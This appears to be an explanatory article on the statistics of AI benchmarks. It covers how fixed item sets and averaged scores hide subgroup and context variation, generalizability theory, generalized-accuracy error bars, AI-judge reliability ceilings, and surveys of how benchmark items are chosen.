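# How fixed AI benchmark item sets miss variation across subgroups and contexts

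## What a benchmark score averages over

An AI benchmark is a standard test consisting of a set of questions or tasks that anyone can give a model, a rule for marking the answers, and usually a public table that ranks models by score. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and people who buy, regulate or study AI systems use those scores as a guide to what a model can do. Most benchmarks reduce performance to one average over a fixed list of questions. A model can have a high average and still do badly for some of the people, languages, subjects or situations that matter to someone reading the score.

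A benchmark is made up of items, each of which is a question or task with a rule for scoring it. An item can be as small as a multiple-choice question. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, each item is a real problem report from a public software project, plus the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The test's 500 items are a fixed item set, which means they stay the same for every model and every evaluation. The aggregate score is the average score over all the items, in this case the percentage of problems that the model solves.

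### Why evaluators keep the list fixed

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded early AI research that fell far short of its promises, and it had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which researchers worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and their systems were scored on separate data they had not seen.

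In principle, an evaluator could draw new test questions for every evaluation. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes how researchers instead drew one set and everyone reused it. This was convenient, and it also let people test new models on exactly the same problem as earlier models.

Cost also favours fixed item sets, because good items are expensive to make. OpenAI had three experts review each of about 1,700 candidate problems to arrive at the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Once the items exist, testing another model costs little beyond the computing time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the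 United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, recommends automatically marked tests because they scale to large numbers of results and treat different models consistently. NIST, the US standards agency, describes such tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

### The weights inside the average

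Suppose a set has n items, and a model gets a score s_i on item i, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The aggregate score is the plain average:

S = (1/n) Σ s_i

Now sort the items into groups, by language, say, or by subject. Group g holds n_g items, and the model's average on them is a_g, so the group contributes n_g · a_g right answers to the total. Adding up the groups and dividing by n gives

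S = Σ w_g · a_g, where w_g = n_g / n

The aggregate is therefore a weighted mean of the group scores, with each group weighted by its share of the items. Taking a plain average treats groups with more items as more common or more important, even when the item counts are only a by-product of how the questions were collected.

SWE-bench shows how such weights arise. Its items come from twelve software projects written in Python. In the original, larger version, the research group Epoch AI counted 850 of 2,294 items from the web framework Django, a weight of 0.37. SWE-bench Verified is a subset selected for clear descriptions and fair tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that Django supplies nearly half of the items in this subset and the five largest projects supply over 80 percent. A model's success rate on Django therefore affects the aggregate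 score about as much as its success rate on the other eleven projects combined. Few people who quote the score as a measure of programming skill would defend that weighting, and most have probably never seen it.

The same thing happens when analysts combine several benchmarks into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which builds such an index, acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would effectively double its weight, even though the questions stayed the same.

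The weights can affect how models rank. In an invented example, two models take a test with 90 percent of its items from group A and 10 percent from group B. Their scores are in percent.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall, 90% A and 10% B | Overall, half A and half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95 | 60 | 91.5 | 77.5 |
| Model 2 | 90 | 85 | 89.5 | 87.5 |

On the test as built, Model 1 scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 and Model 2 scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 85 = 89.5, so Model 1 leads by two points. But if half of the people who will use the model belong to group A and half to group B, weighting the same group scores by 0.5 each gives 77.5 for Model 1 and 87.5 for Model 2, so Model 2 leads by ten points.

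If group A's share of the population is w, Model 1's average lead is 5w − 25(1 − w), or 30w − 25, which is zero at w = 5/6. Model 1 is therefore the better choice on average only for a population in which group A makes up more than about 83 percent. Group A makes up 90 percent of the test, and a reader can't tell from the two published scores that this is close to the share at which the ranking reverses.

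The published score is also compatible with a much lower group B score than the 60 in the table. A model that answered every group A item correctly could score 91.5 overall with only 15 in group B, since 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 15 = 91.5. The overall score reveals less about how badly a model could do on a group when that group supplies a smaller share of the items. If a group supplies 1 percent of the items, a model can fail all of them and still score 99 overall.

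This reversal differs from Simpson's paradox, in which one option is better in every group but looks worse overall because the groups are weighted differently for each option. *Location-Robust Cost-Preserving Blended Pricing for Multi-Campus AI Data Centers* (2025) gives an example from data centre pricing. Product A costs 10 at an expensive site and 4 at a cheap one, while product B costs 12 and 6. But A's customers are mostly at the expensive site and B's mostly at the cheap one, so the blended prices are 9.4 for A and 6.6 for B. Simpson's paradox can't occur on a fixed item set if every model answers every item, because the group weights are then the same for all models. A model that leads in every group therefore leads overall, whatever those weights are. The order of two models can reverse only if each leads in some group, as in the table, and only measurement can show whether real models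 differ in this way.

### The population that a score is supposed to describe

The right weighting, whether 90/10, 50/50 or something else, depends on the target population, meaning the people, tasks and situations about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. A hospital that wants a model to sort incoming patients has a different target population from a researcher who wants to know whether this year's models beat last year's.

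*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes a template in which every evaluation measures the amount of some concept in instances from a population. One of its examples is a tutoring system's average performance on standardised questions, where the population is the mathematics section of the Korean university entrance exam. Another is how often a search assistant's answers contain stereotypes, where the population is the assistant's current use in the United States. If the evaluator chooses the wrong population, the result will be wrong even when the marking is perfect. For example, a team that wants the rate of stereotyping in ordinary use will greatly overestimate it if it takes its instances from sessions in which testers were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

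Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow a similar discipline from clinical trials. They ask evaluators to specify four things in writing before computing anything: the population, how the data will be obtained and handled, the metric, and the method of aggregating it. They object that too many evaluators report a score on a dataset without explaining what it estimates. They use the term "rank reversal" for when an evaluation ranks one model above another that is better on the quantity the evaluator cares about. Model 1's win in the table is a rank reversal for anyone whose users are half A and half B, but it is the correct ranking for someone whose users are 90 percent A.

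Some benchmark builders warn about this themselves. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, states that its pooled accuracy describes the mixture of cases in the released set, not a population of patients in deployment. Even when the proportions are right, accuracy on the exact items in a set can differ from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

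The target population can be divided by subgroup and by context. A subgroup is a part of the population, such as speakers of Swahili, patients over 80, questions on contract law, or bugs in Django. A context is the set of conditions under which someone gives the model an item, including the wording, the answer format, what the model knows about the user, the software around the model, and the setting of use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses a narrower term, "task settings", for how an evaluation presents items and how the model may solve them. Context in the wider sense also includes who is asking and what that person does with the answer.

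Language can define a subgroup or be part of the context, depending on how the evaluator views it. Swahili questions written for Swahili speakers form a subgroup. If an evaluator gives the model an English item and also its Swahili translation, the item is the same and the language is part of the context.

### Variation that the average hides and variation that the set lacks

A fixed item set can miss variation in two ways, and the remedies have little in common.

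Sometimes a benchmark includes items for a subgroup, but the average hides that subgroup's score, as it does with group B's 60 in the table. Anyone who has the score on each item, and knows which items belong to group B, can recover the 60 in minutes and reweight the results to suit a different population. In practice, evaluators often discard this detail. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for them to publish it, including each item's content, the test conditions, the model's response and the score. Every benchmark run already produces these records. Even with the records, no one can compute a group's score unless its items are labelled, and a small group gives only a rough estimate.

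Other subgroups and contexts are absent from the item set. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains no Java and no private company code. In the formula, such a group has a weight of zero, and its a_g is unknown because no model has answered an item from it. Re-analyzing the existing results can't recover a_g and can only put limits on the model's score for the whole target population. If a model scores 90 on a set that covers 80 percent of that population, its overall score could be anywhere from 72 (it fails everything in the missing fifth) to 92 (it gets all of it right). Narrowing that range requires new items. To cover other programming languages, SWE-bench added a separate set, which it lists as 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages.

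A typical benchmark presents each item in one wording and one format, and the evaluator runs it through one piece of software. The score therefore usually doesn't average over different contexts, and the results can't show how performance would vary across them.

The gaps in a benchmark are also rarely random. SWE-bench includes only problems whose accepted fix also changed the project's automated tests, because those tests were needed to mark the answers. Brand and Denain observe that this favours small, isolated bugs, and that the later human review removed vague reports that an engineer with more background might have solved. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns more generally that automating the marking creates pressure to favour whatever a machine can score easily.

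Benchmarks have two other well-known faults, which distort the scores on individual items. Leaked test questions raise a model's score because the model was trained on the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Wrong answer keys cause good answers to be marked as bad. In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and judged that 59.4 percent had seriously faulty tests or descriptions. The problems with weights and absent groups would remain even if every question were secret and every key correct.

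### Ways of finding the variation

Surveys of how benchmarks are built can show which people and tasks the items cover and reveal gaps that no score could. They don't measure how much worse a model does on the people or tasks left out.

When subgroups are present and labelled, an evaluator can report a separate score for each, which is called disaggregated evaluation. This measures each a_g directly. A gap between two subgroups still needs interpreting, because one group's items may be harder. When the subgroups aren't labelled, researchers can search the results for clusters of failures. This can reveal weaknesses no one had thought to look for, but some of the clusters will be spurious, because a search through enough possible groupings will always find one that looks bad by chance.

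Experiments give better evidence of what causes scores to vary. A researcher keeps the item and its correct answer the same and changes one thing about how the item is presented, such as the phrasing or the stated identity of the person asking. If the score then shifts by more than it does across repeated runs of the unchanged item, the new presentation caused the shift. But such an experiment tests only the changes that somebody thought to try.

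In trials with real users, a person has to decide what to ask, how to ask it and whether to believe the reply. A fixed list of questions leaves out this part of the context more completely than any other. Trials cost far more per model than running such a list, and each one covers one group of people doing one task.

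## The statistics of generalizing from a fixed set of items

People who quote a score on a fixed item set usually care about other items, such as the next bug report or the next patient. Many published results leave out the calculation needed to estimate how far the score could be off for those items. Psychologists worked out much of this calculation in the 1960s and 1970s for experiments that used lists of words.

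### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Suppose researchers want to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs. They show 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 50 volunteers, who recognise the nouns 15 milliseconds faster on average. A standard significance test compares that gap with how much it varies from volunteer to volunteer. If the gap is large by comparison, the researchers can conclude that new volunteers would show it too, but only for the same 40 words. A few of the nouns may happen to be very common, and another 20 nouns might have shown no gap.

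E. B. Coleman raised the problem in *Generalizing to a Language Population* (1964), and practice changed after Herbert Clark took it up in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Statisticians call a factor fixed when the study includes every case of interest, and random when the cases stand in for a larger population. Researchers were treating their volunteers as random and their words as fixed, then drawing conclusions about language in general. Clark's remedy starts from two test statistics. F1 compares the effect with its variation across people, and F2 compares it with its variation across words. They combine into a single, stricter statistic:

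min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

If F1 is 12 and F2 is 3, min F′ is 36/15, or 2.4. An effect that looked strong across people is then too weak to support a claim about words in general.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to estimate how often such tests produce false positives. In extreme cases, F1 or F2 alone produced them at least ten times as often as it should. The corrected tests were very conservative when the words differed little from each other, so they could miss real effects. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, credit Clark with a profound effect on how psychologists analyse such data, but they were still correcting common misconceptions about the method 26 years after his paper.

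AI evaluators make a similar mistake when they run the same items several times and calculate error bars from the differences between runs. These error bars show how much the score would vary between runs of the same tasks, but not how much it would vary with different tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds this mistake in MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0, three tests of AI agents.

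### Generalizability theory

While Coleman was writing about words, Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser were developing a more general theory for tests of people. The older approach, classical test theory, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single random error term. Their *Theory of Generalizability* (1963) reinterpreted reliability as how well one can generalize from an observation to a universe of observations that someone could have made instead. A pupil's universe score is the average over all of those observations, across every possible essay topic, examiner and exam day.

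The full theory appeared in a 1972 monograph by the same three researchers and Harinder Nanda. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, note that most researchers date the theory from that book, although most of the work behind it was done in the 1960s. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, describe the theory as one of "multifaceted errors". A facet is a source of variation, such as the topics or the examiners, and each facet has its own variance component.

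An analysis starts with a generalizability study, or G study, which estimates the variance components from data in which several facets vary. A decision study, or D study, then uses those components to predict how precise another design would be. For example, an exam board could use data from four examiners and ten topics to work out whether it would do better to spend money on a fifth examiner or on more topics.

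The theory's summary statistic is the generalizability coefficient. For AI benchmarks, with models in place of pupils, it is

Eρ² = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_error)

Here σ²_model is the variance of the models' universe scores, and σ²_error is the variance of the errors that can change how the models compare. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and evaluators often treat 0.8 as the minimum for a usable test. It depends on the models as well as the test. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 6, the coefficient is 36/(36 + 4), or 0.9. If the models are closely matched and their universe scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the coefficient for the same test is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

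### Two accuracies, two error bars

In February 2026 NIST applied this kind of reasoning to AI benchmarks in AI 800-3, the report that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

Language models usually have some randomness in their answers, so a model has a probability p_i of getting item i right. Two variance components follow from these probabilities:

σ²_between = the variance of p_i from item to item

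σ²_within = the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance between repeated tries at the same item

If the model tries each of n items k times, the variance of its average score is

for benchmark accuracy: σ²_within/(nk)

for generalized accuracy: σ²_between/n + σ²_within/(nk)

The two formulas differ by the term σ²_between/n. This term is needed to estimate performance on the population, because another sample of items could be easier or harder. It can be left out when the question is only about these n items, since another evaluation would use the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived the second formula by assuming that a benchmark's questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population.

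For example, a model might score 80 percent on 200 items with ten tries each, with σ²_between = 0.12 and σ²_within = 0.04. When every answer is either right or wrong, these two components add up to the average score times one minus the average score, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance for benchmark accuracy is 0.04/2,000 = 0.00002, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.4 percentage points. For generalized accuracy, the variance is 0.12/200 + 0.00002 = 0.00062, and the standard error is 2.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 79 to 81 percent for these 200 items and 75 to 85 percent for items like them.

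Suppose a second model scores 83 on the same items, with similar variance components. The two models will tend to do poorly on the same items, which makes the comparison more precise than either score alone. If their probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across items, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.5 for generalized accuracy. The 3-point lead is then nearly five standard errors for benchmark accuracy but only 1.2 for generalized accuracy, so it is solid evidence that the second model is better on these items and weak evidence that it is better on others. NIST found that some pairs of real models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

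More tries per item can do little about this. With one try per item, the standard error for generalized accuracy would be 2.8 points. Ten tries bring it down to 2.5, and a million would still leave it above 2.4. Using the same 2,000 tries on 2,000 different items would have reduced the standard error to 0.9.

The textbook method divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of n. NIST found that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, and the formulas also explain why. In a single run of the example, the method gives a standard error of 2.8 points, twice the correct value of 1.4 for accuracy on these 200 items.

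Evaluators sometimes set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero so that every rerun gives the same result. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. In an example where p_i is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns each probability above one half into 1 and each one below it into 0. This removes the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, which makes the score a less precise guide to other items.

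### Items that come in groups

Both formulas assume that items are drawn independently, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. The mathematics test MGSM, for example, has 2,500 items, which are 250 problems, each written in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French is likely to fail it in German too, so the ten versions provide less information than ten separate problems. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

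The software projects in SWE-bench Verified raise the same problem. If an evaluator wants to generalize to new projects, the variation between projects adds a term to the variance:

σ²_project × Σ w_g²

where w_g is again each project's share of the items. With twelve equal projects, the sum would be 1/12. But Django supplies nearly half of the items, so its square alone contributes more than a fifth. For questions about other projects, the test's 500 items are therefore less informative than an equal number of items from each of five randomly chosen projects would be.

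### Splitting the variance with a mixed model

NIST's report recommends estimating these components with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. A simple version for m models and i items is

log(p_mi / (1 − p_mi)) = θ_m − b_i

The left side is the log odds of a correct answer, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. θ_m is the ability of AI model m, and b_i is the difficulty of item i. The regression is a mixed model because it treats abilities as fixed effects and difficulties as random effects. The difficulties are usually draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. Treating them as random follows Clark's advice about words.

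This kind of analysis can use the answers of many AI models at once to estimate how hard each item is, and NIST got narrower intervals from it than from simpler methods. The added precision depends on further assumptions. For instance, in the simple version above, an item that is hard for one AI model is hard for all of them. If one model is weak in Swahili and another in chemistry, the analyst has to add terms to represent those differences.

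NIST tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the different methods gave similar accuracies and differed mainly in the width of their intervals. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics and biology questions. Questions that their writers had labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level all had about the same median difficulty for the models, so those labels would be little help to an evaluator trying to pick out the items a model is likely to fail.

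The BIG-Bench Hard collection of reasoning tasks includes Penguins in a Table, in which a model answers word problems about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies, in which it decides whether an argument is logically valid. A set of the tested models averaged about 83 percent on both tasks. These models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on Penguins in a Table than on Formal Fallacies, but their performance varied more from question to question.

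For any single model, these two patterns go together. If the model averages 83 percent, the two components must add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so a larger between-question component means a smaller within-question one. At one extreme, a model always gets the same 83 questions out of 100 right. At the other, it has an 83 percent chance on every question. A user of the second model could get nearly everything right by taking a majority vote over several tries, while a user of the first would get the same 17 questions wrong each time. Only the first model could have a weak subgroup, if those 17 questions have something in common.

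NIST used the same decomposition to compare languages on Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of general knowledge. The decomposition can show whether a model's errors in a language are concentrated in certain questions or spread across all of them.

### Contexts are a sample too

The formulas so far treat the context as fixed, as it is in a typical benchmark. Suppose the evaluator instead draws c contexts at random from those that matter and tries every item in each of them. The variance of the score as an estimate for all such contexts and items becomes

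σ²_context/c + σ²_between/n + σ²_within/(nk)

where k is the total number of tries per item, split evenly over the contexts. Suppose a model's average score varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that σ²_context is 0.0025. The other components are as before.

| Items | Contexts | Tries per item in each context | Total tries | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
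| 200 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 5.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.9 |

With one context, adding items cannot reduce the error below 5 points, because n does not appear in the context term. Spreading the ten tries per item over ten contexts reduces the error to 2.9 points with no extra model calls.

This is a slight simplification, because a rewording may help on some items and hurt on others, and that part of the variation does average out as the evaluator adds items. Only a shift shared by the whole set remains however many items are added. If a different person had written each question, many quirks of wording would cancel out. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that the same people or pipeline usually produce all the questions in a benchmark, so the items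 share habits of style and structure.

Because of the floor, error bars that ignore context become less reliable as a dataset grows. Messing shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In a simulation, language models replaced the human voters, and the target was the average result over three judges and five wordings of their instructions. A conventional 95 percent interval, based on one judge and one wording, worked reasonably well with 100 matches per model. With 2,000, it contained the target only 78 percent of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and wording.

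The 5 points in the table are an assumption, and the true figure can be much smaller. In Messing's tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings. Wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance of the overall estimate, and differences between items accounted for most of the rest. For that test and those wordings, adding items first was the right way to spend the budget. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they hit the length limit. Messing excluded it as a different task, but including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70 percent. The size of the context component therefore depends heavily on which contexts the evaluator counts, and that choice has to be based on knowledge of how people will use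 the model.

### One context gives no estimate of the context component

An evaluator who used a single context can't estimate σ²_context. Suppose the context moves the model's average by s. Every score then includes the same s, which cancels out of every comparison between scores. The results would look the same whether s were zero because context doesn't matter or 8 points because this context happens to be favourable. The usual formula for the variance across c contexts divides by c − 1, which is zero when c is 1.

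Repeating the test in the same context can give false reassurance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model marked 20 responses twice with identical instructions. The marks didn't change, so the reliability coefficient was a perfect 1.000, as it would have been for a bad judge that repeated its marks exactly. Varying the wording of the instructions made it possible to estimate the missing component, but not precisely. In simulations with three wordings, 90 percent of the estimated coefficients fell between 0.667 and 0.988.

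A few contexts are generally enough to detect a large effect but too few to measure it precisely. Suppose an evaluator tries three contexts and estimates a standard deviation of 5 points between them. If context effects are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.6 to 31 points. With the same estimate from ten contexts, it runs from 3.4 to 9.1 points. Small numbers of models and tests also make estimates of the generalizability coefficient imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 for one set of safety benchmarks, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

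### The item-count ceiling with AI judges

The 5-point floor applies to a model's own score. Comparisons between models are often more robust, because a context that lowers every model's score by 5 points leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Only contexts that affect some models more than others can change a ranking, and only variation of this kind is counted as error in the generalizability coefficient.

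Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked through what this means for benchmarks on which a language model marks the answers. The judge is part of the scoring rule instead of the context, but the arithmetic is the same. Some judges rate a particular model more highly than other judges do, and σ²_model×judge measures how much they disagree in this way. If a benchmark uses one judge, adding items removes every other source of error, and the coefficient approaches

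σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×judge)

This is a ceiling that adding items cannot raise. To measure it, Anand collected about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, each combining one of 14 models with one of three prompt setups. Nine judges marked answers to items from three public benchmarks and from a set Anand selected to separate the systems well. With the six judges that were current models, the ceilings were 0.93 for Anand's own set, 0.92 for Arena-Hard, 0.83 for AlpacaEval 2 and just under 0.80 for MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, a single judge could therefore never reach the usual threshold of 0.8, but five judges could reach it with 30 items.

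The ceiling depends on which judges the evaluator includes. The other three judges were a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate of a judge already on the panel. With all nine judges, every ceiling fell below 0.8, and MT-Bench's fell to 0.60. With 30 items, MT-Bench would then need 25 judges for its coefficient to reach 0.8.

The marking method mattered even more. In these tests, each judge gave each answer a mark from 0 to 5. When Anand instead asked judges which of two answers was better, they largely agreed about the systems, and the ceiling rose to 0.986. This part of the study covered only 11 systems, but even the low end of the interval, 0.934, was above the MT-Bench ceiling with either panel. One judge was enough, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The order of the answers is part of the context, and an evaluator who always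 used the same order could not see this bias in the results or reduce it by adding items.

A high coefficient also doesn't mean the judges are right. On a summarisation test with human ratings, Anand raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96 by adding items and judges, but the correlation between the judges' ranking and that of human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 before levelling off.

### Which population do the items represent?

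The formulas for generalized accuracy assume that the items are a random sample from a wider population. For most benchmarks, nobody drew such a sample or specified the population. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 39 percent relied at least partly on whatever data was readily available.

An analyst can still calculate an interval for such a set, but it describes the population defined by how the items were collected. For SWE-bench, that population would be more bug reports from similar public Python projects, with fixes that also changed the automated tests. A mixed model estimates how much difficulty varies among items of that kind, but it gives no information about private Java code. The population also has the same subgroup proportions as the benchmark, so a subgroup that supplies 90 percent of the items makes up 90 percent of the population.

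More items of the same kind can make this error harder to notice. Suppose the kinds of items in a benchmark make up four fifths of the target population, and a model scores 80 on them but would score 60 on the missing fifth. The model's true average is 76. With the 200 items and ten tries of the earlier example, the interval of 75 to 85 happens to include 76. With 2,000 items and one try each, the interval shrinks to 78 to 82, which excludes it. Messing similarly warns that a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech will give precise but incomplete estimates.

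*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a set of points on a scale of difficulty and formally defines mismatches and gaps in coverage. These definitions can help show, for example, that a test has too few hard items. But two items of equal difficulty can come from different subgroups, so good coverage of difficulty doesn't guarantee good coverage of people, languages or topics.

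Treating the items as fixed is sometimes correct. A developer who wants to know whether a change broke anything can compare two versions of a model on the same items, and needs only benchmark accuracy. An evaluator whose items make up the whole population also needs only benchmark accuracy. If the items make up most of the population, the standard correction multiplies the between-item term by 1 − n/N, where N is the population size. For example, a clinic might use 250 standard questions with its patients and test a model on a random 200 of them. With the variance components from the earlier example, the standard error is 1.2 points instead of 2.5.

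The clinic can make that correction because it drew its sample from a list of all 250 questions. A benchmark built from whatever exam papers or bug reports were available has no such list, and its scores can't show what the collectors missed. To find those gaps, an evaluator has to look at where the items came from and how the builders chose them.

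## Surveys of how benchmarks choose their items and whom they represent

Researchers can learn a lot about a benchmark without running a model on it, by reading the paper that introduced it, counting the languages and countries in its items, and checking which spellings its answer key accepts. Several teams have done this since late 2024, some for a single benchmark and others for hundreds.

### How 445 benchmarks got their items

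The largest of these surveys, *Measuring what Matters*, appeared in November 2025. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not seem to introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. A group of 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. In a check on 50 papers, the automatic screening had discarded one of the nine that a human would have kept.

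The reviewers recorded how each benchmark's builders had picked their items from all the items they could have used. Many builders combined several methods.

| Method | What the builders did | Used at all (%) | Only method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Mapped out the kinds of task and chose items to cover them | 55.2 | 17.5 |
| Criterion | Took the items in a larger collection that met set rules | 46.2 | 10.8 |
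| Convenience | Took data that was readily available | 39.3 or 27.0 | 12.3 |
| Random | Defined a space of tasks and drew items at random | 17.1 | 7.0 |

The paper's wording supports two figures for the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling. In one passage, 12.3 percent relied on it alone and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which adds up to 39.3 percent. A later passage gives 27.0 percent as the total.

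The other figures suggest that the total for convenience sampling is 39.3 percent rather than 27.0 percent. The last column adds up to 47.6 percent, so the remaining 52.4 percent of benchmarks should each have used at least two methods. Counted once per method, those benchmarks must add up to at least 104.8 percentage points. Targeted, criterion and random sampling account for 83.2 of these, so convenience sampling must account for at least 21.6. It accounts for 27.0 if its total is 39.3 percent, but only 14.7 if its total is 27.0 percent. The lower total would be possible only if the reviewers had left at least 3 percent of the benchmarks without any of the four methods.

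All of these shares are rough. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement over 30 questions was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the sampling method it was only 0.122. Random sampling is probably still the rarest method, because its share is so far below the others, but the order of the other three could easily change with different reviewers. Error bars for generalized accuracy depend on random sampling, which few benchmarks use. Targeted sampling can cover a subject better than random sampling, but the builders choose the proportions of each kind of item, so those proportions don't estimate how common each kind is.

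Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers a user's question. Agreement on this point was also poor, at 0.146. About 43 percent reused data from earlier benchmarks, so gaps in one benchmark can carry over to later ones. Only 16 percent gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models.

Builders did much better at breaking down their results. The reviewers answered yes 363 times and no 91 times when asked whether a paper gave scores for any subset of its items. Readers of the original paper can therefore usually see some of the variation behind the average, but the subsets may be difficulty levels or task types rather than groups of people.

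The survey counts each paper once, so an obscure benchmark affects these percentages as much as one that every developer uses. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which would include SWE-bench Verified.

### MMLU and knowledge of the United States

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, all from English-language sources. Developers often translate MMLU to test models in other languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined the questions they were translating.

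The team took 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all, and recruited 200 annotators. At least three annotators read each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or a dialect of English. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them applied one of these labels, and 792 questions, or 28 percent, met this threshold.

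The sample included 50 questions from each subject regardless of the subject's size, so the 28 percent is an average over subjects, not the share of all MMLU questions. In the humanities, 68 percent of the questions were culturally sensitive, compared with about 3 percent in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. All 50 questions in Moral Scenarios were culturally sensitive because the instructions refer to moral standards in the United States.

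The study's best-known figure is that 84.9 percent of questions needing geographic knowledge concern North America (64.5 percent) or Europe (20.4 percent). These North American and European questions make up roughly one in six of the whole sample. Of the culture labels, 86.5 percent were for Western culture, and most of those questions were about the United States. Translation does not change these shares, because a question about American law is still about American law in Swahili.

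Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages, first on the whole sample and then on its two parts. On the culturally sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total. On the other questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total. The difference was largest in languages with plenty of digital text, where 6.8 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.3 on the rest. Models from the Aya Expanse and Command R families tended to rise on the sensitive questions. Both families come from Cohere, whose research lab led the study.

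These figures probably overstate the effect of culture. The other questions make up 72 percent of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the ranking on the whole sample. There are fewer sensitive questions, so chance has a larger effect on their ranking. The two sets also differ in subject. Humanities make up 56 percent of the sensitive questions and 10 percent of the others, while science and technology make up 3 percent and 45 percent. A model that is relatively good at history and law will therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions even if it has no advantage in cultural knowledge. To isolate the effect of culture, a researcher would have to compare the sensitive questions with random sets of the same size and subject mix.

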